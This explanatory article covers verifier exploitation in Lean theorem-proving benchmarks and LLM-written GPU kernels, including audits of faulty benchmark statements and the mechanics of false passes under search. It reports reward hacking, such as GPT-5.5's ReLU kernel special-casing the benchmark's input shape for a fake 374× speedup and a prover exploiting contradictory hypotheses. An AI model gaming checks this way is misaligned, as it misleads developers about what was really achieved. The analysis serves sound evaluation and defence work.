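# Verifier exploitation in formal proving and automated code optimization

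## What an exact checker checks

Formal proving means writing mathematical statements and their proofs in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. Automated code optimization uses software, now mostly large language models, to rewrite a program so that it gives the same results in less time. In both fields, a program called the checker, instead of a person, accepts or rejects each submission, and the score is based on acceptances and running times. Verifier exploitation occurs when a submission passes the check without doing the task the check is meant to test.

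Automatic checks take little effort to run, so developers can use them to pick one answer out of thousands of attempts, or to train a model by rewarding every submission that passes. Both uses depend on how reliably a pass indicates a correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) sets out the usual view. It classes unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with expected ones, as imperfect verifiers because wrong programs sometimes pass them. It classes a proof checker as an "oracle verifier" with no false positives, meaning that every proof it accepts is correct. This is nearly right, but an accepted proof establishes only the particular statement that was checked, so it matters which statement that is.

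### From a sentence to a score in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people (and now models) write theorems and proofs for a machine to check. Take the sentence "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". Somebody must first put it into Lean's language, where ∧ means "and":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
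```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement. P and Q are arbitrary propositions, h names the assumption that both hold, and the goal follows the last colon. The remaining lines are the proof script, a series of commands called tactics in Lean. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller ones, Q and then P, and each `exact` proves one of them using the matching half of h.

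Lean next turns the script into a proof term, a fully explicit object that records the proof. This translation is part of what Lean's official manual calls elaboration. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type of natural numbers. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair. For the same theorem, the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* give the term `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which swaps the two halves of a pair.

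The term then goes to the proof kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof establishes a formal statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing proof kernels, explains that the kernel works out the term's type and tests whether it matches the type that the theorem declares. The tactics play no part in this step. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst result of a tactic bug is a confusing error message, because the kernel would reject a bad term. Users must still trust the consistency of Lean's logic, the kernel's code, and the underlying machine and system software. They do not have to rely on one team's code, since The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* lists separate versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself.

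The last part is the harness, the code that feeds submissions to the checker and computes a score from the verdicts. For example, a prover that passes 80 of a benchmark's 100 problems scores 80%.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide this route into informal problem, formalization, prover, proof kernel and reported metric, and note that only the proof kernel gives mathematical certainty. Nothing in Lean compares the English sentence with the first line of the code. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a checklist for anyone who announces a proof. Most of its questions concern the state of the code, such as whether it compiles and whether the proof uses only Lean's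 standard axioms, and an author can settle these with a few commands. The last question is whether the work proves what its author claims, which no command can settle. A reader can answer it at a glance for a theorem as small as `swap`, but a statement that depends on dozens of library definitions needs an expert to check it carefully.

### From a reference program to a speedup

In this field, "kernel" can also mean a GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. It is unrelated to a proof kernel, which checks submissions, and is itself a kind of submission.

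The standard set-up comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task starts from a reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The model must write a replacement, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU kernels. In the prompt's worked example, the reference program returns `a + b` for two rows of 128 numbers, and in the example solution each parallel thread adds one pair of numbers.

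The harness compiles the replacement, draws random inputs of the prescribed shape, runs both programs and compares the outputs. It cannot insist on identical outputs. Computers round fractional numbers, and a GPU kernel that adds up a long list in a different order will get a slightly different total. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark, set it at 10⁻³: an output y passes against a reference value r if

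|y − r| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 · |r|

so that where the reference gives 2, anything from 1.997 to 2.003 will do.

If the outputs agree on five random inputs, the checker times both programs. In the original benchmark, each program gets three warm-up runs and then 100 timed runs, and the speedup is the reference's average time divided by the replacement's. The main score is the share of tasks on which the replacement is both correct and faster than the reference by a chosen factor.

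Passing a test on five inputs is much weaker evidence than a proof, because the theorem above holds for every P and Q, whereas the test covers five points in an enormous space. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure can decide, in general, whether two programs agree on all inputs, and they defend random testing as the practical substitute. They tested 100 generated GPU kernels with five inputs and then with a hundred, and the verdicts matched every time: 50 passed on all inputs, 19 gave wrong values on all of them, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned outputs of the wrong shape. This is decent evidence that five inputs are enough to catch ordinary bugs, which tend to spoil every output. But a program that is correct only on the kind of input the harness draws would pass a hundred draws as easily as five.

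### Specification, checker, harness

There are, then, three places where exactness can leak.

The specification is the formal statement or reference program that represents the intended task. When the two differ, a solution can pass the check without doing the task. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can mean something different. Audits of prover benchmarks have found hundreds of faulty statements.

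The checker is the program that accepts or rejects a submission. In formal proving it is the proof kernel, and in code optimization it is a test that compares outputs on sample inputs. A checker leaks when it accepts something that does not meet the specification. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, using inputs between 0 and 1. The model's GPU kernel passed by returning its input unchanged.

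The harness can make a score misleading even when the verdicts are right. KernelBench's usual timing setup leaves a standard hardware acceleration off for the PyTorch reference. Turning it on cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88× on tasks that chain several operations. Some of the speedups reported for the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system for writing GPU kernels, also came from a fault in its evaluation code.

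When a test suite is the only record of what a program should do, it is both the specification and the checker. But the distinction matters when someone tries to fix a flaw. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that reviewing the statements in a benchmark will not fix a bug in the proof kernel, and restricting the tactics will not restore a missing hypothesis. In KernelBench, Zhang and colleagues caught the ReLU shortcut by adding tests with negated inputs. They also found three tasks whose reference program outputs zero for every input. Extra tests could not help there, because a GPU kernel that returns zeros without computing anything is correct on every input, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the three tasks.

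### Why search finds the leaks

Systems that prove theorems or optimize code can find a gap in a checker so narrow that no ordinary user would ever encounter it, because they make a great many attempts and keep whatever passes.

Suppose a problem has no solution: the theorem is false as written, or the program already runs as fast as the hardware allows. Every pass on it is then a false pass. If one attempt passes falsely with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore

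1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.001, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of a false pass. The chance rises to about 3% at n = 32, one half at n = 693, and almost 1 at n = 10,000. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, drew 10,000 attempts per problem. The formula is standard probability, and *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a system which keeps trying until a checker accepts will eventually commit to an answer.

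Most problems do have solutions, and there the thing to know is what share of the passes is false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works it out by Bayes' theorem. Let α be the chance that an attempt is correct and ε the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and assume that correct attempts always pass. The false share is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the checker accepts an incorrect attempt with probability ε = 0.001 and the model solves a problem half the time, one pass in a thousand is false. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, 91% of passes are false. The same checker can therefore be excellent on easy problems and nearly worthless on very hard ones, where searches run longest.

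The formula for n attempts assumes that they are independent and that q is the same throughout, which is rarely true. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be, though for correct answers rather than false passes. A small language model solved an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them; the measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. False passes presumably cluster in the same way. An average q of 0.001 might mean a small risk on every problem, or it might mean a certain false pass on one problem in a thousand and no risk on the rest, in which case further attempts change nothing. Uneven risk therefore makes the formula overestimate the risk across a benchmark. Feedback has the opposite effect. When a system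 sees why an attempt failed and builds the next one on it, later attempts are more likely to pass, whether or not they are correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could use such feedback to fit the tests without fixing the bug.

Training on the reward raises q itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned reward before, and a false pass earns as much as a true one. If training lifts q from 0.001 to 0.1, the probability of a false pass in 32 attempts rises from 3% to 97%. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimization raises the measured reward through something other than the task it was meant to measure. Stroebl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models trained on imperfect verifiers "may learn to exploit weaknesses". In 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues made the firmer claim that provers trained in this way will find and exploit any loophole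 that increases reward. Training can only reinforce what the model has produced at least once, so "any" is too strong, but a training run includes so many attempts that even a loophole the model finds only occasionally can be reinforced.

Code optimization has a further weakness because the fastest program is usually the one kept. A real GPU kernel has to read its data and write its results, which limits its speed. A fake that skips the work has no such limit, so faked speedups tend to be the largest. The ReLU shortcut scored 374×, the highest figure Zhang and colleagues saw in the benchmark, while a GPU kernel they present as a model of genuine optimization reached 8.5×. If half of all attempts are correct and one in a thousand is a fake that outruns every correct one, a random pick among the passing programs is a fake about once in 500 times, however many attempts there were, but the fastest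 of 1,000 attempts is a fake 63% of the time. Iyengar proves more generally that, with many attempts, the reliability of the top scorer depends on how reliable answers are at the very top of the scale, not on the average reliability of accepted answers.

### What "exploit" implies about intent

An exploit is a submission that passes the check, deliberately or not, without doing the intended task. A program that generated code at random would eventually produce exploits too.

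Some cases do look deliberate. GPT-5.5's ReLU code first tests whether the input has the exact shape used in the benchmark, 4,096 by 393,216. If it does, the code returns the input unchanged; otherwise it runs a proper ReLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is deliberate reward hacking. The shortcut was not a slip, since the code also contains a correct version. Whether it was cheating is less clear, because the model's prompt included the function that generates the inputs, and Ouyang and colleagues describe that function as specifying the exact inputs that the GPU kernel needs to handle. Read literally, this makes positive inputs, which ReLU leaves unchanged, part of the task, and the shortcut a legitimate though useless optimization. The code alone can't show whether the model was following that reading or cheating. Either way, the score of a 374-fold speedup is wrong, because the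 code skips ReLU rather than making it faster.

The Lean Language Reference's chapter on validation distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This rule makes sense whether or not a model intends to cheat, because a long search for something that passes can find a bug in the checker just as a deliberate attempt to cheat can, and the same precautions catch both.

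## Flawed theorem statements in prover benchmarks

A prover benchmark is a list of formal statements, each meant to express a problem that people have already solved. When a statement misrepresents its problem, the score no longer measures whether the prover can solve that problem. Five Lean benchmarks appear throughout the audits: miniF2F (488 problems, mostly from school competitions), ProofNet (371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks), FormalMATH (5,560 problems, from olympiads to university courses), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025 along with a prover).

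### What the audits counted

Users noticed the errors before anyone counted them systematically. In *ProofNet fix*, a post on the Lean community's chat server, Poiroux (2024) estimated that more than a quarter of ProofNet's formal statements differed in meaning from the English text, and offered a corrected version, now called ProofNet#.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues carried out the widest audit. They wrote static checkers, programs that inspect a statement for known hazards. One checker looks for subtraction between natural numbers and reports a finding if it can't prove that the number being subtracted is never the larger one. Other checkers look for more serious faults: concrete values that refute the theorem, hypotheses that contradict one another, and axioms, which are assumptions that a file declares without proof. Findings of these more serious faults count as mechanically certified.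 Across 13 released variants of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, the checkers made 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified.

Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F. Two of those contain the same statements in a different arrangement, so the totals count their 74 findings twice. Most findings (3,250) come from the full FormalMATH collection. The findings are warnings and can be wrong. When the team checked 55 of the warnings about ProverBench by hand, 42 were real.

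The count of 398 certified issues needs a similar correction, because 199 of them are axioms in ProverBench. Putting an axiom in a problem file is bad practice, but it doesn't always invalidate the theorem. Some ProverBench files use an axiom to assume the result of part (a) of an exercise in part (b), which is harmless if part (a) is true. Of the other 199 issues, 141 are in the full FormalMATH collection and affect at most 2.5% of its statements.

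Mechanical certificates, however, catch only a small part of what is wrong. In the original ProofNet, the static checkers certified five issues. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit that combined Lean proof attempts, a language model judge and human review, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet formalizations (28%) were mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but did not match their exercises. The same procedure found unfaithful statements in six other benchmarks at rates from 4.8% to 60%. *Ground False* attributes this range mainly to how carefully people had curated each benchmark.

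In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked every miniF2F problem by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Only 16 of the original statements were unprovable. Many of the other corrected statements were true but easier than the competition problem, or different from it in some detail. A benchmark's error rate therefore means little unless we know whether it counts only false statements or every departure from the source.

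### How a statement goes wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call a mismatch between a formal statement and its source problem a fidelity fault. Fidelity faults are the largest group and include missing conditions, mistranslated goals, wrong number types and unexpected behavior in Lean's arithmetic. They are separate from evaluation loopholes, which let a harness accept something that isn't a proof, and from maintenance faults, which build up as Lean and its mathematical library change or come from an incorrect source problem.

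A missing hypothesis can make a theorem false. One CombiBench problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is marked in red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, so it was false, because there is only one red point if all 997 coincide.

Removing a hypothesis usually makes a theorem stronger, because the theorem then claims more, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe statements with missing hypotheses as weaker than intended and therefore easier to prove. Their main example shows how hard it is to judge the effect of a missing hypothesis. A ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and on which T still takes all its values. The Lean version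 leaves out "finite-dimensional", and the audit concludes that the theorem fails without it. The Lean statement is unfaithful to the exercise but still true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. This follows from the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

Leaving a condition out of the conclusion does make a problem easier. Another ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup, meaning a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p, for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean statement doesn't require p to be prime, so a proof can take p = 1 and use the subgroup that contains only the identity.

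Dropped subgoals have the same effect. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the sides a, b and c of a triangle, asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0,

and then asks when equality occurs. The original miniF2F statement contains only the inequality. A contestant who handed in that much would lose marks, but a prover gets full credit.

Lean's arithmetic causes errors that are harder to see. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so the library assigns conventional values where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Subtraction that stops at 0 is one such convention; dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative number also give 0. These conventions are consistent and cause no trouble for a mathematician who knows them.

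In FormalMATH problem 5164, the subtraction rule ruins the theorem. The problem compares two sets: M contains the numbers a² + 1, and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b run through the positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, every member of M is also in N (take b = a + 2), and N contains the extra number 1. M is therefore a proper subset of N, which is what the problem asks the prover to show. The Lean version makes b a natural number, and b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever 4b is larger than b²:

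| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 over the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 over Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Lean's version of N is {5, 10, 17, …}. It no longer contains 2, which is still in M, so the inclusion is false. Instead, this N is a proper subset of M. The code looks just like the textbook formula, but no prover can solve the problem as written.

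Division by zero is often less destructive, but it changes the work. A miniF2F problem from a 2021 American competition asks for the x that satisfies

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53.

On paper, the values −3, −4 and −11/3 are excluded because each makes a denominator zero. In Lean, the left side equals 8/3, 3 and 2 at these values, respectively. None of these equals 144/53, so the theorem is still true with the answer 3/4, but the proof must handle three cases that a student wouldn't consider.

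Experts disagree about whether a formal statement should include hypotheses that its denominators are not zero. A miniF2F problem from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination included three such hypotheses, which Ospanov and colleagues removed because they gave help that the contestants had not received. Joseph Myers, who maintains a separate collection of IMO problems in Lean, adds such hypotheses unless they are obvious, because a fraction in ordinary mathematics already implies that its denominator is not zero. Both versions of the 1990 problem are true, and either could reasonably be called faithful to the original.

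Lean can also hide small writing mistakes, because by default it may treat an undeclared symbol in a statement as a new variable that can take any value. In one ProverBench problem, the goal is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all the variables are positive integers. The Lean version introduces z as a name for xᵐ + yⁿ inside a hypothesis, but then uses z in the conclusion, where that definition doesn't apply. Lean treats this second z as an arbitrary positive integer. The formal statement is therefore that 4kxy − 1 never divides any positive integer, which is false for k = x = y = 1 and z = 3.

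Some other items are flawed because the original English problem was wrong, so a more careful Lean translation would not have fixed them. A ProverBench problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the English problem has swapped x and u. Research papers have similar gaps. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal. In seven of the source papers, the theorem was false as printed because an assumption, usually a trivial one, was missing.

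### Contradictory hypotheses and mathd_algebra_275

If a benchmark includes a false statement, no prover can earn the point for it. When a statement is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses contradict one another, a prover can earn the point without proving the intended theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction.

An early CombiBench version of problem C6 from the 2011 IMO shortlist is flawed because it omits one small condition. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. To express "minimal", the Lean statement assumes that no number N′ smaller than N is a period of the word. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period in Lean because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption therefore contradicts a provable fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives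 the contradiction in a few lines without addressing the combinatorics. Adding the condition 0 < N′ repairs the statement.

Axioms can do the same damage to a whole file. In *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) asked what quality control DeepSeek had done on its new benchmark, and other members began to work through the problems. One problem concerns a linear function T from pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declares T as a variable and states the two values as axioms. In Lean, such axioms apply to every possible T, including the zero function, so they imply that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser, a participant, proved a contradiction from them in one line, and another participant, Alex Meiburg, estimated that a third of the dataset contained axioms.

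*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's own prover scored 59.1% on ProverBench. Rute warned that proofs from contradictory axioms might have inflated this score. DeepSeek had not yet released the proofs, so this was unconfirmed.

The same thread produced a confirmed case, in miniF2F. Problem mathd_algebra_275 says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5, and asks for the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 6x + 2. Squaring the given equation and multiplying by 11² yields the answer, 121/25. The Lean hypothesis is, in essence,

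`(11 ^ (1/4)) ^ (3*x - 3) = 1/5`

Nothing in the statement marks the exponent 1/4 as a real number, so Lean treats it as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem with the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces the stated goal with the task of deriving a contradiction. The proof is valid but contains nothing about fourth roots. Ren and colleagues reported that the model solved all 70 algebra problems that the miniF2F test set takes from the MATH collection, including this one. Not counting this proof would lower the overall result from 217 to 216 out of 244, or by 0.4 percentage points.

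Thomas Zhu, who reported the case, wrote that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. The training method makes this plausible. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted. Some training problems came from automatic translation, which is prone to producing contradictory hypotheses. Ren and colleagues also kept only problems that the model could already solve but that were still challenging for it. This filter discards false statements, since they have no proof, but it keeps any vacuous statement whose contradiction the model sometimes misses, and a model could learn from such statements to look for contradictions.

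The proof itself is weak evidence that this happened. The problem belongs to the test set, which DeepSeek kept out of training, so the model had not practised on it. Honest proofs use `exfalso` all the time, for example to rule out an impossible case. Simplifying a hypothesis is an ordinary way to start, and here a single simplification command exposes the contradiction. The model also had up to 8,192 attempts. Zhu pointed out that Kimina-Prover, a rival system, had not found the trick, but the two systems differ in many ways besides any taste for contradictions. A proper test would give the model matched sets of sound and vacuous statements before and after reinforcement learning, and count how often it looks for a contradiction in each. Zhu offered no such comparison. The proof is an exploit whatever led to it, but the claim that the model learned to exploit errors remains a reasonable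 guess. (A bug in Lean that affected some of DeepSeek's other proofs is a separate matter.)

The error remained after several rounds of corrections. DeepSeek used a version of miniF2F that the makers of Kimina-Prover had already revised, and repaired three more statements, but not mathd_algebra_275. Another company, Harmonic, had corrected that statement in its own version, which few others used because it divided the problems differently between validation and test. Zhu submitted a fix to the Kimina team's version, and its maintainers accepted it the same day.

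### Scores that move both ways

False statements lower scores. If 28% of ProofNet's statements are false, a perfect prover can reach only 72%. Ren and colleagues reported 37.1% on ProofNet's test half. If false statements are equally common there, this would be about 52% of the maximum possible score.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how faulty statements affect prover scores. They took 20 statements from four benchmarks, each with a mechanically proven fault, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were all unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model, solved three, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers, so this kind of fault had lowered their scores by only two or three problems.

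Unprovable statements lower a prover's score, while weakened ones raise it, and the corrected miniF2F shows both effects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved five of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable before the correction. Of 40 problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as simplified, it solved 36 before they restored the missing content and 29 afterward. Of 45 that they classed as excessively simplified, it solved 37 before and 27 afterward. The net loss of 12 problems accounts for nearly all of the drop in its overall score from 73.4% to 68.1%.

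How much of that drop corrects an inflated score depends on what counts as a faithful translation. One of the excessively simplified problems is to find the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean statement introduces coordinates for two different points, assumes that both lie on the curve and the line, and requires the distance between them, which leaves out none of the mathematics. The replacement defines the curve and the line as sets of points in a Euclidean plane and takes their intersection. This is closer to the English wording but much more awkward to work with in Lean. A prover that solves only the original can do the mathematics but has trouble with Lean's geometry library.

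Ospanov and colleagues also report a much larger change, from a score of 40% on the original miniF2F to 70% on the corrected one. These figures come from a different experiment, which starts from the problem in English, as a contestant would. A translation model writes the problem in Lean, human experts pick a version that compiles and matches the text, a prover makes 32 attempts to prove it, and the experts compare the proved theorem with the original competition problem. Both figures use strict scoring, which gives no credit for proving an excessively simplified theorem.

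The headline gain of about 30 points, from 40.2% to 69.7%, compares two different provers. With the better of the two translation models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 40.2% to 60.2% on the test problems, and a stronger prover, Goedel-V2, rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, so each gained about 20 points. Little of that gain came from proving more theorems, since the share of problems on which Lean accepted a proof from Goedel-V2 fell from 77.5% to 74.2%. Scores rose because the English and Lean versions of the problems now agreed, which meant that more of the accepted proofs matched their problems.

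### What the remedies catch

Some precautions take almost no effort. With Lean's automatic binding of undeclared symbols turned off, the stray z in the ProverBench problem would have caused a compilation error. Google DeepMind publishes a version of miniF2F with the source text of each problem above its Lean statement, so readers can easily compare the two.

Static checkers are fast and give the same answer every time, and one that looks for unguarded subtraction would flag FormalMATH problem 5164. But they can't detect that a statement omits half of the question, because the question isn't part of their input. Many of their warnings are false alarms, since the condition that makes a subtraction or division safe may be in a definition elsewhere. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to filter out the false alarms, with mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed seven of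 the 42 real defects among the 55 hand-checked warnings.

A language model can also compare the English with the Lean directly. On a set of 92 problems, each checked for six types of error, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87%, and 30% of its flags were correct. The set contained many known errors, so a larger share of flags would be false in a cleaner benchmark. This kind of check reduces how much an expert has to read, but it can't be relied on to correct statements by itself.

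Part of the apparent false-alarm rate may come from errors in the labels. *Fyan* (2026) tested a language-model audit on 300 labeled statements, and the audit rejected 39 that were labeled consistent. After the labels were checked, only ten of the 39 still counted as false alarms.

Newer models have also found errors that people missed. After human authors had written and reviewed the 50 *Annals* statements, the team audited them three times, twice with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and once with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations (22%). People then confirmed and fixed these mistakes, and nobody has found another since the release.

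Ammanamanchi and colleagues call human review the gold standard, and nothing better yet exists for a final decision, but it does not reliably catch unfaithful statements. More than half of the statements in ProofNet, which people curated, were unfaithful by the standard of *Ground False*. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses one of them, an exercise meant to hold for vector spaces over both the real and the complex numbers. ProofNet's makers accepted a Lean version that covers only the complex case, but later annotators rejected it. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of formalized conjectures with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October 2026.

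Reviewers also disagree when they only have to compare two versions of a statement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced ProofNetVerif, 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet exercises that people had marked as faithful or not. *SemantEq* (2026) rechecked test items marked faithful and changed 102 of them to "not equivalent". Some of this disagreement arises because the original reviewers compared each translation with the English, while the recheck compared it with a reference version in Lean, and a translation can match the English but differ from a faulty reference.

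Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend using the keyword `proof_wanted` to publish statements that have no proof yet. Most benchmarks end such statements with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, and later code can cite it as though someone had proved it. `proof_wanted` checks that the statement is well formed without making it available for citation. This prevents a prover from citing the theorem it is supposed to prove, but it does not improve the statement's fidelity, so Problem 5164 would still be false.

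Translation experiments by Ospanov and colleagues show how a check holds up under stronger search. When a translation model called Herald had one try per problem on the original miniF2F test set, a language-model judge approved 49.6% of the results, and human experts approved 55.3%. With 128 tries, the judge's approval rate rose to 97.5%, but the experts' rose only to 62.7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, and a later one may have been correct. Even so, the judge seemed strict on single attempts but approved nearly everything when it had many candidates, and Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more samples give it more chances to err.

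Proof search can also find flaws in a benchmark. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) suggested that DeepSeek use its prover to search its own benchmark for false statements and contradictory hypotheses, and that it write private proofs of the trickier problems. A proof of a statement's negation shows that the statement is false, and a proof of False from its hypotheses alone shows that it is vacuous; Lean can check both. Stronger provers make exploits more likely, but they also make these flaws easier to find beforehand.

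Ospanov and colleagues published a proof of every statement, but the static checkers reported three counterexamples in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F. A theorem with a valid proof has no counterexample, so either the reports are wrong or the checkers were run on different files from the ones with the proofs.

A formal statement can be true and consistent but too weak, for example if it gives an inequality without its equality case. Neither proving the statement nor failing to find a contradiction will reveal this flaw, so someone has to compare the statement with its source. A proof that is much too easy is a useful warning, as it was for Erdős problem 124, where an AI system settled a weaker version than Erdős intended.

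## Open problems solved in a weaker form than intended

In late November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved a problem of Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years. The Lean proof is correct, but there was a dispute over which problem it solved, because Erdős had posed the question in two forms and Aristotle settled only the easier one.

### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

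Problem 124 concerns finite sets of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of numbers, one for each base, whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. Carl Pomerance had observed that the answer is no whenever the fractions add up to less than 1, so the condition is necessary.

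A number whose base-d digits are all 0 or 1 is a sum of distinct powers of d. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a file in the Formal Conjectures collection, contains two versions of the problem, which differ in the powers they allow. Aristotle proved the version in which the powers of each base start at d⁰ = 1. The other version, which Burr, Erdös and colleagues posed in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), starts the powers at dᵏ for a fixed k of at least 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor greater than 1.

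Having 1 available makes the problem easy. All the powers can be put in one list in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base. By Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive integer is a sum of entries from such a list, each used at most once, if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the total of those before it. This works because if the earlier entries produce every number up to their total S, and the next entry a is at most S + 1, then adding a to those sums extends the range to S + a.

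To check the condition, take any power x in the list other than 1, and any base d. If dᵐ is the smallest power of d that is at least x, the powers of d below x add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

These totals add up to at least x − 1 over all the bases, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. The criterion therefore applies, and the result holds for every positive integer, not only the large ones.

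The argument fails if the powers start higher. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of distinct entries equals 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15. A proof must show that such gaps eventually stop. The condition on common factors also matters, because if every base were even, every sum would be even.

### How the mismatch came to light

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic co-founder Vlad Tenev's announcement: "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute." Mathematicians were more cautious. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the Lean statement "before everyone goes crazy" and noted that the solution was very short. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website,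 answered about two and a half hours later.

Buzzard suspected a fault in the Lean statement, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, reports that the statement included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof never used it, so the error did no harm. The mismatch that mattered was between two English versions of the problem. Bloom explained that the easy version came from two obscure problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997, while the harder version, which Aristotle's proof did not appear to address, was in the original 1996 paper.

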